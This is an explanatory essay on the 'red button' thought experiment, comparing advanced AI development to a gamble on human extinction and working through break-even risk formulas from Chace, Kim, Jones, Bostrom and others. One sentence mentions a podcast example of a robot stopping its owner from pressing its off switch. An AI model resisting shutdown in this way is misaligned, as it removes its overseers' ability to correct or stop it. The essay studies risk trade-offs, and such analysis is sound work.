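# The red button thought experiment about risky AI development

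## The button and the argument built on it

The red button thought experiment compares building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to pressing a button that would probably bring enormous benefits but might kill everyone. The AI is usually superintelligence, a system that exceeds human ability in virtually all intellectual tasks. Some writers use the button to predict that AI companies will take the risk. Others use it to argue that the companies should, or that governments should stop them.

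A fairly complete version comes from Calum Chace, who writes and lectures about AI. He asks you to imagine that you are in his laboratory and he is showing you a Big Red Button. If he presses it, everyone gets a very long, healthy and prosperous life, the environment recovers somewhat and inequality falls. Pressing it may also drive humanity extinct. He can't give the exact probability of extinction, but estimates it at between 2% and 25% within five to ten years. He then asks whether you would want him to press the button. Chace has put this question to audiences around the world, most of whom end up voting no, and he regards the scenario as a fair description of where AI development is heading.

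Chace wrote this about a year after ChatGPT came out, but gambles with the same structure already existed. In January 2022, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a gamble that didn't involve AI, with a 51% chance of getting a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. This kind of button is different from the off switch in an example on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where a coffee-fetching robot stops its owner from pressing the switch. It is also different from the red-or-blue puzzle in *Oooh, a provocative philosophical conundrum* (2026), where everyone on Earth presses one of two buttons and the blue-pressers die if red gets a majority.

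### What the different versions change

Dae-shik Kim (2026), a professor at the South Korean university KAIST, published his version in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning about extinction. Kim starts with two identical buttons on a desk. One pays you 1 trillion won (about $746 million) and the other kills you painfully, but you are free to press neither. He then increases the number to ten buttons, of which nine pay the trillion won and one kills you, your family, your friends and every other human being. Those odds are close to an estimate that was in the news that month. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

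Kim concludes that no rational person would take the ten-button gamble. That seems right, but largely because of the prize. One person collects the money while about eight billion others bear the risk for nothing, whereas in Chace's laboratory scenario everyone who might die also stands to gain. Split equally, a trillion won is roughly nine cents per person, so anyone who gives real weight to other people's lives should refuse at a 10% risk, and should still refuse if the risk were thousands of times smaller. Later in the column, Kim replaces the money with limitless energy, cures for disease and the reversal of ageing, which he calls the trillion-won prizes awaiting humanity. These are much closer to what Chace offers. Refusing was easy when the prize was money for one person, so the ten-button gamble doesn't show that refusing is the only rational choice when the prizes are these.

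Another version is set on a television game show. Of 100 identical briefcases on stage, 65 are empty, 30 hold a ticket that wins everybody in the studio a huge sum (say $1 billion each), and 5 hold poison gas that kills the whole audience. You are in the audience. Most of the people around you don't understand the game, and a few are already rushing the stage to open a case. The gas would kill only people in the studio, so this is a lesser disaster than extinction, and by far the most likely result is that nothing happens. The bigger change is that you no longer have a finger over the buttons, as Kim's reader does, with the option of walking away. You can only decide whether to try to stop somebody else, and how far to go.

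In *Should we build ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Kruger gives the decision to everyone. Experts know how to build the system, but will do so only if a majority of people vote yes. They expect a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance that every human dies, the same odds Kim uses. Utopia here means no disease, lives as long as people want, and more wealth for each person than the richest person alive has today. The vote removes the complaint that a handful of people are choosing for the rest, although the minority who vote no still die if it goes wrong.

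The essay *Mourning a life without AI* reduces the gamble to one life. It describes a button with a 60% chance of killing the essay's author and a 15% chance of sending the author to a utopia for billions of years. The author expects pressing it to be vastly better on average than living a normal life, but would still be very scared to do it.

### Where the gamble breaks even

All of these versions lead to an expected value calculation, in which each outcome's value is multiplied by its probability and the results are added. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a simple case in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* while explaining a colleague's move into AI safety. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of everyone alive. Their work would either prevent extinction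 and save everyone, or make no difference. Eight million is the average over those possibilities, weighted by probability, and is not the number they would save in any possible future.

For the button, set the value of catastrophe (human extinction) at 0. Call the value of the present state of things, with whatever future it leads to, S. Call the value of success H, and the probability of catastrophe p. Not pressing is then worth S. Pressing is worth H with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p)H. Pressing comes out ahead when

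(1 − p)H > S

which, after dividing both sides by H and rearranging, is the same as

p < 1 − S/H.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which pressing and not pressing are equally good. Suppose success would make the world 10% better than it is, so that H is 1.1 times S. The break-even risk is then 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. It is 50% if success would make the world twice as good, and 90% if ten times as good. It approaches 100% as H grows relative to S, but never reaches it. If success would be no better than the present, the break-even risk is zero, so no risk is worth taking.

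These results, particularly the 90%, may seem less strange when pressing the button is seen as a bet. Someone who presses it stakes S, everything of value in the present, to win H − S, the improvement. If the improvement is a tenth of the stake, the odds must be at least ten to one in favour. If it is nine times the stake, a rational gambler can, by this reckoning, accept odds of nine to one against.

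Solving the formula for H shows how good success would have to be for each version to be worth playing. The game show has three outcomes, so opening a briefcase is worth 0.30H + 0.65S. This exceeds S when 0.30H is more than 0.35S, so H has to be more than about 1.17 times S. The empty cases don't affect this threshold because opening one leaves everyone where they were. It depends only on the 5 deadly cases and the 30 winning ones, which together give a risk of one in seven. The same calculation works for the personal button if nothing happens in the remaining 25% of cases, which the essay leaves open.

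| Version | Chance of the worst outcome | Value of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Chace | 2% to 25% | 1.02 to 1.33 times the present |
| Kim, ten buttons | 10% | 1.11 times |
| Kruger | 10% | 1.11 times |
| Game show | 5%, with a 65% chance of no change | 1.17 times |
| Cowen's second Earth | 49% | 1.96 times |
| *Mourning a life without AI* | 60%, with a 25% chance of no change | 5 times |

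Most of these multiples are surprisingly low. If a world without disease, poverty or early death is at least a third better than this one, Chace's button is worth pressing even at the highest risk in his range. The personal button requires a multiple of five, and it offers a billion years, which is more than ten million ordinary lifetimes.

One choice of scale that affects the answer is putting catastrophe at 0. Someone might think extinction is worse than that, for instance because of the suffering leading up to it. If catastrophe has the value C, the break-even risk becomes (H − S)/(H − C). If C is as far below zero as S is above it, the break-even risk drops from about 9% to just under 5% for a 10% improvement, and from 90% to about 82% for a tenfold improvement. The choice of zero point therefore matters proportionally much more for small improvements than for very large ones.

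The other choice is what to measure. Expected utility is calculated like expected value, but with outcomes measured by utility, a scale that can give later gains less weight than earlier ones. If we simply count Earths in Cowen's gamble, pressing gives 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 on average, slightly better than the one we have. If utility instead grows with the square root of the number of Earths, the second adds only about 0.41 to the 1 we get from the first. Pressing is then worth about 0.72, and the break-even risk falls from 50% to 29%. Bankman-Fried's first reaction to the gamble was a similar caveat. He said that if the second Earth were in our own universe, people might have colonised it anyway, so duplicating the Earth might not double the value. With a 49% risk, a shortfall of just under 2% is enough to reverse the answer.

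*Flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad*, an essay that sides with Bankman-Fried on this one question, states the prize as slightly more than double "everything I value" and asks what that could mean. The question is worth asking of any version. If the prize doubles everything the chooser cares about, the figure already accounts for any diminishing returns. If it doubles planets, people or income, diminishing returns may reduce its value a lot. The formula works in either case as long as S and H are measured on the same scale.

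Nicholas Decker states the formula in words in a blog post on whether to accept the risk from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). Decker thinks that for a utilitarian, someone who judges choices by the total well-being they produce, the decision depends on the extinction risk (p), how well humanity would do without AGI (S) and how well it would do with it (H). One reader replied that most people who fear AI would agree, and think the extinction risk dominates the calculation. If that's correct, much of the disagreement over AI risk is about the values of these three numbers, and both sides could accept the same inequality.

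### The premises

Written out, the argument for expecting or wanting a press goes like this:

Premise 1: There is one gamble, with two outcomes (success and catastrophe) and known odds.

Premise 2: Success is worth enough to outweigh the risk. That is, p is below 1 − S/H.

Premise 3: The person who decides whether to press values the outcomes in that way.

Premise 4: That person maximises expected value.

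Conclusion: That person presses.

Some versions don't satisfy the first premise. Chace gives a range instead of a probability, the game show adds a third outcome, and *(M)ending the World*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, has a "big magical button" with no stated odds. Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse because readers who imagine holding the button use their own values. The difference between them matters once the button belongs to a company. Premise 4 can describe either how people choose or how they ought to choose, and what follows from it depends heavily on which the writer means.

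### Will press, should press, must be stopped

"Developers will press" is a claim about what particular people believe and want. It rests on premises 3 and 4, taken as facts about their psychology. The known odds in premise 1 and the worthwhile prize in premise 2 matter only as things the developer believes. The developer would still press even if the odds were badly wrong and the prize was imaginary.

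*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks*, from AI Impacts, gives the example of a person deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model so far. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the model that threatens humanity's existence. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career, so to them a 1% risk of losing it is less bad than losing a tenth of their career. If calling off the project would damage their career by more than that, they deploy the model. This prediction holds even if the gamble is dreadful for the rest of the world, because it depends only on the values of the person deciding.

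A developer could press the button even while expecting to lose. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a cynical explanation for why anyone would build a machine that kills its builders too: they assume that somebody else will build it if they don't, and they might as well get rich first. The page treats this as an oversimplification of human psychology that may contain a little truth. In the formula, such people no longer believe that refusing gets them S.

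The most quoted piece of direct evidence is hearsay. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, said he had heard about a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies who was asked about an 80% chance of utopia against a 20% chance that everybody dies. The co-founder reportedly said he would clearly accelerate. The interviewer, Steven Bartlett, had heard almost the same story from a friend, so there may have been two such conversations, or both men may have heard about the same one. By the formula, the answer is reasonable for anybody who thinks utopia is at least 1.25 times as good as the present. But it is a secondhand account of an unnamed man's reply to a hypothetical question, and people don't always do what their own expected values recommend. *Mourning a life without AI*, for example, accepts the calculation but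 expresses fear of the button.

"Developers should press" has almost the reverse requirements. It does not depend on premise 3, which concerns what a developer wants. It does require the odds to be right and not merely believed, the prize to be worth the risk on some defensible scale of value, and maximising expected value to be the correct way to choose. Bankman-Fried accepted the last requirement. When Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about society's welfare, he said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* responds to longtermists, who give great weight to the very distant future. It urges deep reluctance to impose large, concrete harms on people alive today for speculative benefits that would take billions of years to arrive in full. A reader who agrees will measure S mainly by the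 remaining decades of people now living, and a cure for ageing looks like a very large multiple of those decades.

Even so, a good gamble isn't necessarily one that a company may make on everyone else's behalf. Harris's complaint about the co-founder is that six people are deciding for eight billion, and he would presumably still object if the odds were much better than 80 to 20.

"They must be stopped" depends on the prediction that developers will take the gamble, since otherwise there would be nothing to stop. It also requires either a reason to think the gamble is bad for people in general, which means denying premise 2 on their behalf, or a reason why nobody may take it however good it is. Stopping the developers must also be feasible. Chace's demand is relatively mild. He wants regulation, and a public that understands enough about AI to ask for it. Kim wants development to stop, even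 if only briefly. In his column, he holds both that no rational person would press the button and that the gamble is already under way. Both could be true if the developers are irrational, but more likely they assign different values to S, H and p than he does. In that case, telling them that the bet is irrational won't persuade them to stop, which is a reason to look to governments instead.

People who want to stop the gamble often name a risk above which nobody should take it. Under the formula, such a threshold implies a limit on how much success could improve the world. Bartlett mentioned a billionaire friend who thinks even a 5% chance of the outcomes people warn about is reason enough not to build. If the outcome is extinction and expected value settles the question, the friend is right only if success would make the world no more than about 5% better than it is now. Hardly anyone who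 talks about curing every disease believes the gain would be that small. So the friend, like most people who raised their hands in Chace's audiences, is probably rejecting premise 4.

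## How much extinction risk higher living standards can justify

The billionaire who thinks a 5% risk is already too high may not have to reject premise 4. Success could make everyone many times richer yet improve their lives by only about 5%, if they were already comfortable and extra money did little for them. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) shows how far this defence holds. Jones asks when a society should keep using an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In a later talk, *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) calls this the Oppenheimer question, after the scene in the film where physicists check whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They report that the chance is really small, and Jones asks how small it would have to be to justify going ahead.

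### Paying for growth with yearly risk

In the first of Jones's two models, society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) by 10%, about five times the average growth rate of the United States over the past 150 years. Each year also carries a fixed chance of extinction, δ, which Jones sets at 1% or 2%, and he admits that he made both numbers up. To simplify the math, he assumes that society chooses T in advance and that all the growth and risk then arrive at once. The chance of survival is e^(−δT). Survivors stay at the new level of consumption forever, and without the AI there is no growth.

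Weighing growth against the risk of death requires putting a dollar value on life. US government agencies use about $10 million per life when they decide, for example, how safe to make a road. Jones divides this by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, which gives $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

This valuation determines whether to switch the AI on. At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the expected loss from a year of use is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The AI raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth using. At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12%, so the AI should stay off. How heavily people discount the future makes no difference, because the loss and the gain both last forever.

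How long to leave it on depends on how the price of life changes as people get richer. Jones uses the formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where u is the utility of a year with consumption c. When γ is 1, the second term becomes log c, and economists call this case log utility. Gamma (γ) is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2 and an eighth as much if it is 3. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, with death counting as zero. For each gamma, Jones picks the ū that makes a year of life worth six years' consumption today.

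Richer people get less from another dollar, so they would give up more dollars for another year of life. At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because 1% of that equals the 10% yearly gain in consumption from the AI. With log utility, this happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. A higher gamma means that the value of an extra dollar falls faster as people get richer, so the AI should run for less time. With a gamma of 2, it should run for four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% at a total risk of 4%. With a gamma of 3, it should run for 2.4 years at a total risk of 2%.

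At a one-in-three risk, another year of growth stops being worth another year of risk. The break-even risk is higher, at 40%, which is the most the same society would accept if it had to choose between the whole 55-fold increase and no increase.

### A tenfold rise in a single step

The effect of gamma is easier to see with one risk and one prize. The following one-period illustration uses Jones's utility function but is simpler than either of his models. Suppose that pressing the button multiplies everyone's consumption by ten, once, and that consumption otherwise never changes. If today's consumption is 1, the utility of the present, S, is 6 for every gamma. With log utility, the utility of success, H, is 6 + ln 10, or about 8.3. The break-even risk is then

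1 − 6/8.3 ≈ 28%.

With a gamma of 2, ū is 7 and H is 7 − 1/10, or 6.9, so the break-even risk falls to 13%. With a gamma of 3, ū is 6.5, H is 6.495 and the break-even risk is 8%. All three risks are far below the 90% we get by treating ten times the consumption as ten times the value.

Once gamma is above 1, larger gains in consumption barely raise the risk they can justify, because utility has a ceiling, ū, that no finite amount of consumption can reach. With a gamma of 2, the average American already has a utility of 6, and the ceiling is 7. Ten times the consumption raises utility to 6.9, a hundred times raises it to 6.99, and infinite consumption raises it to 7. The break-even risk for infinite consumption is 1/7, or about 14%, hardly more than for the tenfold rise. Log utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds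 unappealing. In his talk, he says he doesn't need a fourth flat-screen TV or a third iPhone, but he does need more days of life.

### Growth that would happen anyway

Jones's second model is closer to the button. Society faces a one-time risk of extinction as soon as it starts using the AI. If everyone survives, consumption grows by 10% a year for ever, compared with 2% a year if society refuses to use it. An imaginary social planner makes the choice by adding up everyone's utility. The death rate is 1% a year, and the planner discounts the future by another 1% a year after allowing for births. Jones sets gamma at 1.01 to approximate log utility.

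| Gamma | One-step illustration, tenfold rise | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, immediate infinite consumption | Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Jones: 1.01) | 28% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 13% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 8% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a gamma of 2 or 3 and an unchanged death rate, Jones's break-even risks are much lower than those in the illustration, mainly because refusing no longer freezes living standards. Ordinary growth takes people towards the same ceiling, only more slowly, so less of the improvement depends on AI. Jones's formula for infinite consumption multiplies the one-step figure (1/7 for a gamma of 2, 1/13 for a gamma of 3) by a fraction that accounts for ordinary growth (1/2 and 1/3 respectively), which gives 7.1% and 2.6%. With growth of 10% a year instead, the benefits take time to arrive, and the figures fall to 4.9%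 and 1.9%.

With near-log utility, the justifiable extinction risk instead rises from 28% to 35%. Consumption passes ten times its starting level after about 23 years and keeps growing, and because utility has no ceiling, all the later growth adds to it.

Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds 2% growth without AI to the yearly-risk model as well. The largest effect was to cut the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

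The paper came out in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), and Jones has since quoted lower figures. His slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) give 33% for log utility and 2% or less for a gamma of 2 or 3. In the talk, the figures for 2 and 3 are 2% and 0.5%. The exact limit should therefore not be given much weight, but every version shows a drop from about a third to a few per cent or less. The billionaire's 5% is almost exactly the working paper's limit for a gamma of 2.

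### When the prize is a longer life

That defence only works if wealth is the only benefit. An AI that could produce 10% growth would probably also cure diseases, so Jones calculates the break-even risk if it also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The break-even risk rises from 4.9% to 29% with a gamma of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a gamma of 3. Jones says in his talk that this surprised him, because he had perhaps been a half-a-percent person beforehand and his own preferences now implied accepting 25%.

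The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of longer lives. Extinction and medicine both change how long people live, so the planner can compare them directly, and a death from cancer counts the same as a death from AI. Most of the 26.5% doesn't depend on gamma. In the model, the death rate and the discount rate together determine how much the future is worth. Halving the death rate lowers their sum from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more even if nobody gets richer. The break-even risk for this change alone is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%.

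The result also depends heavily on discounting. Jones gives an example with no discounting and a fixed number of births, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. In the main model, lowering the discount rate until the future counts almost fully raises the limit for infinite consumption with halved mortality above 90%, even with a gamma of 3. If AI does nothing for mortality, the same change pushes the limit toward zero, because an almost undiscounted future is at stake. Caring more about future generations can therefore lead the planner to accept either much more or much less risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality.

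Part of the 90% comes from population growth, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), points out that an AI able to double lifespans could surely change birth rates too. If it doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk rises from 30% in Jones's version to 52%. If extra people count for less as the population grows, the figure falls to 36%, or to 8% with a stronger version of that assumption. These changes concern whether it is good to create more people rather than how rich anyone is, and estimates of gamma can't settle that question.

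Chace's button offers everyone a very long and healthy life, so a high gamma is a weak reason not to press it. Anyone who expects AI to defeat ageing but still refuses a 5% risk of extinction needs a different argument.

### Which gamma to use

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objected that accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction is not how humans function. Jones agrees, and says the result taught him that "I'm not log utility at all". That's a reasonable way to learn about one's own preferences, but it makes the model less useful as an argument. If we choose gamma by asking which risks seem acceptable, the model's result can't be independent evidence about which risks are acceptable.

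*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) provides independent evidence, collecting 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how people spread their consumption over time. After correcting for publication bias, Elminejad and colleagues find a mean of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. That range includes both the gamma at which a one-in-three risk is acceptable and those at which a 5% risk isn't. With a gamma of 1.5, which harsimony gives as the typical measured value, Jones's second model has a break-even risk of about 10%, the same as the risk in Kim's and Kruger's versions. These calculations also assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond anything people have experienced, but we can learn little from someone's choice between stocks and bonds about how much they would value a hundredfold rise in consumption.

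In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach far stricter limits than Jones. In the main example of the April 2026 version, gamma is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. Under these assumptions, the planner should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%.) If gamma is 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

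The value placed on a year of life explains most of the difference. Jones bases it on what governments spend on safety, whereas Growiec and Prettner assume that living at bare subsistence is worth exactly as much as being dead. Their results require today's consumption to be about 47,000 times subsistence. With a gamma of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth more than 400 years' consumption, compared with Jones's six. Using six in the same example raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones's limits are easier to believe, because hardly anyone spends on their own safety as though a year of life were worth 400 years' consumption.

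The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. In the one-step illustration with a gamma of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 26%, twice the average American's limit. Someone who consumes four times the average should accept only about 3%. The founders of AI companies are much richer than that, so if they press the button, extra consumption is probably not the reason, unless their gamma is unusually low. Jones wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs aren't very risk-averse. Growiec and Prettner suspect the same of the few political leaders and chief executives who will probably make the decision.

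### From road safety to extinction

The $10 million figure comes from decisions about roads, bridges and pollution, where each person's risk is small. In the model, with a gamma of 2, a 6% rise in consumption compensates for a 1% risk of death, but a 10% risk requires consumption to triple, and above about 14% no amount is enough. It is uncertain whether real people's preferences follow this curve, though it is at least right that the required compensation rises faster than the risk.

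Extending the argument from one person's death to everyone's is harder to justify. In Jones's model, a 10% chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because either way each individual has a 10% chance of dying. Jones accepts that many people feel these are different, and that treating extinction as worse could lower his limits on acceptable risk. One reason for the feeling, according to Growiec and Prettner (2025), is that people can partly hedge against individual deaths by having children, but not against extinction.

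In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner suggest that any extra weight on extinction would just add to the discount rate. But a higher discount rate can make a one-time, immediate risk more acceptable, which is the opposite of the intended effect. In their example with a gamma of 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 0.2% to 3% increases the acceptable risk from 0.08% to 0.28%. A more direct way to add weight is to give extinction a value below zero. If that value is as far below zero as the value of the present is above it, the break-even risk for a tenfold rise in living standards with a gamma of 2 drops from 13% to 7%.

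### What 10% growth leaves out

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell disputes the ceiling. He imagines a society, the Golden Horde, where people can consume only horses. Its economists would find that utility levels off as people get more horses, and might conclude that growth had little left to offer. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than a member of the Horde with unlimited horses and nothing else. New kinds of goods raise the ceiling, so an estimate based on existing goods may be too low. If AI raised it from 7 to 14, infinite consumption in the one-step illustration would justify a risk of 57% instead of 14%. Trammell's objection seems right, but how much extra risk it justifies depends on how many new kinds of goods would arrive without AI, because only the additional ones count in favour of pressing.

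In a later essay, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that growth rates are a poor measure of AI's benefits. In one of his examples, food is at first the only good, and its supply grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. The supply of food still grows by 5% a year, but the supply of quartets grows by only 1%. People are better off with the music, but measured growth falls from 5% towards 1% as they spend a larger share of their money on it. AI might therefore transform people's lives while producing only modest measured growth, or produce 10% growth while making much less difference to them.

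The gains may also come later than the danger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links", such as deciding which hypothesis to test, will hold back growth until machines can do nearly all of them. Harm can arrive sooner, because damaging a single link may be enough. In his earlier model, if the faster growth began 20 years after society took the risk, the break-even risk for a gamma of 2 would fall from 4.9% to about 2.3%.

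The commenter in the LessWrong thread who objected to the one-in-three risk also doubted that everyone would benefit equally. Jones's model can't represent unequal benefits because its planner gives everyone the same consumption. With a gamma above 1, growth that went mostly to people already rich would add very little utility, so the break-even risk would be even lower.

Both of Jones's models also treat the risk as fixed, although safety research might reduce it. He says it may be best to wait until the risk can't be lowered further, then apply calculations like his to whatever remains. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models how research during a delay could lower the risk. Jones has since estimated that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing it would be justified in most of the scenarios he considered. A 4% risk is below the working paper's limit for a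 gamma of 2, but pressing the button now would be a mistake if a short delay could lower the risk to 2%.

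## What is lost by not pressing

People die during the wait for a safer button, about 170,000 every day, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses these deaths to argue for pressing the button. His argument surprised some readers, since his earlier work had done much to make people worry about extinction from AI.

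Bostrom compares everyone now alive to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it. Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is the wrong comparison because someone who declines to play simply goes on living. His argument concerns S, the value of not pressing in the break-even formula. For each person alive today, not pressing means a few more decades of life at most, rather than the present continuing indefinitely.

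### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's first model measures S and H in years of life. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, roughly a life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of just over 30. He also assumes that if superintelligence cured ageing, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, so they would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Jones got 25% from a doubling of life expectancy, and Bostrom's figure is higher because he multiplies it by 35. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%, which is still above the top of Chace's range.

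In the 97% figure, a year of life in the 31st century counts as much as next year. Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3% a year, which lowers the break-even risk to 44%. People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He allows for this with a mild curve from health economics, which would lower the 97% only to 93%. A more cautious person might accept at most a 10% risk of immediate death to double their remaining life. If a curve of the same type describes their preferences, they should accept a 42% risk for 1,400 years. That is less than half of Bostrom's limit, but still far above the 10% in Kim's and Kruger's versions.

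The gain from longer life would mostly disappear if a life were complete at about 70 and further years added little to it. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He thinks it seems attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't measure how much anyone would value a ninth century of life.

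Failure could also be worse than death. A commenter on the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that large numbers of people might end up in inescapable servitude to whoever controls the AI. If that were as bad as 1,400 healthy years are good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

### How long to wait

The 97% limit applies to a choice between pressing now and never pressing. But people could also press later, after more safety research, so Bostrom next models how long they should wait. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year until the launch, and that research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year.

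Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it a year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points, which adds 28 years to everybody's life expectancy (2% of 1,400). But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of another 1,400 years. That loss also averages 28 years per person. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so there is little reason to wait, and the best delay is eight months.

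Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the delay gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk (about 0.105 if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year). The initial risk affects how long the risk takes to fall to p, but not p itself.

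| Share of risk removed each year | Press when the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A commenter noticed the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

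The acceptable risk falls from 97% to 19% if research can remove a tenth of the risk each year. The 97% figure is therefore no reason to press now for anyone who expects that rate of progress, even if they care only about how long they live. Waits are short when progress is very slow, because there is little to wait for, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. In his reply *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk. The basic model gives this result only if safety research achieves nothing, which hardly anyone expects.

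Safety research might also speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. In a more detailed version of the model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, then 25% for a year, then 5%. If the system existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If it were five years away, people would do better to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years than to spend the five years on research first. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom made up these rates, and the advice is dangerous if the rapid progress never comes or if the developer doesn't pause.

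He also warns that attempts to pause could backfire. A temporary ban could become permanent, or chips and algorithms could keep improving during it, so that AI advances more suddenly and dangerously once it ends. For these reasons, he says his models don't support any particular policy on their own. That caveat is easily lost, as in the heading Jack Clark (2026) gave his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445*, "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

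### How fast people are really dying

Bostrom's short waits depend heavily on the assumption that 2.5% of people die each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it puts far too many deaths in the next few years, because most people now alive are young enough to have several decades left.

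With a death rate of 0.8%, waiting a year at a 20% risk takes about 9 years off life expectancy but still adds 28. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, people should then wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and press when the risk is about 6% instead of 19%. The exact wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages. But correcting the death rate still changes the answer more than most of the variations Bostrom tries.

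The average also hides a conflict between old and young. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research again removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. By the same formula, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to press after about four months, when the risk is still 48%. Someone who expects another 60 years should want to wait nearly 13 years, until it is 13%. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, favours pressing earlier, because the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

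### Other ways to stay alive

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky accept that superintelligence could be wonderful but call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They want humanity to take the time to do the job properly. This answers the 97% calculation well, but it answers the waiting model less well, because that model already allows for delay and counts the people who die during it.

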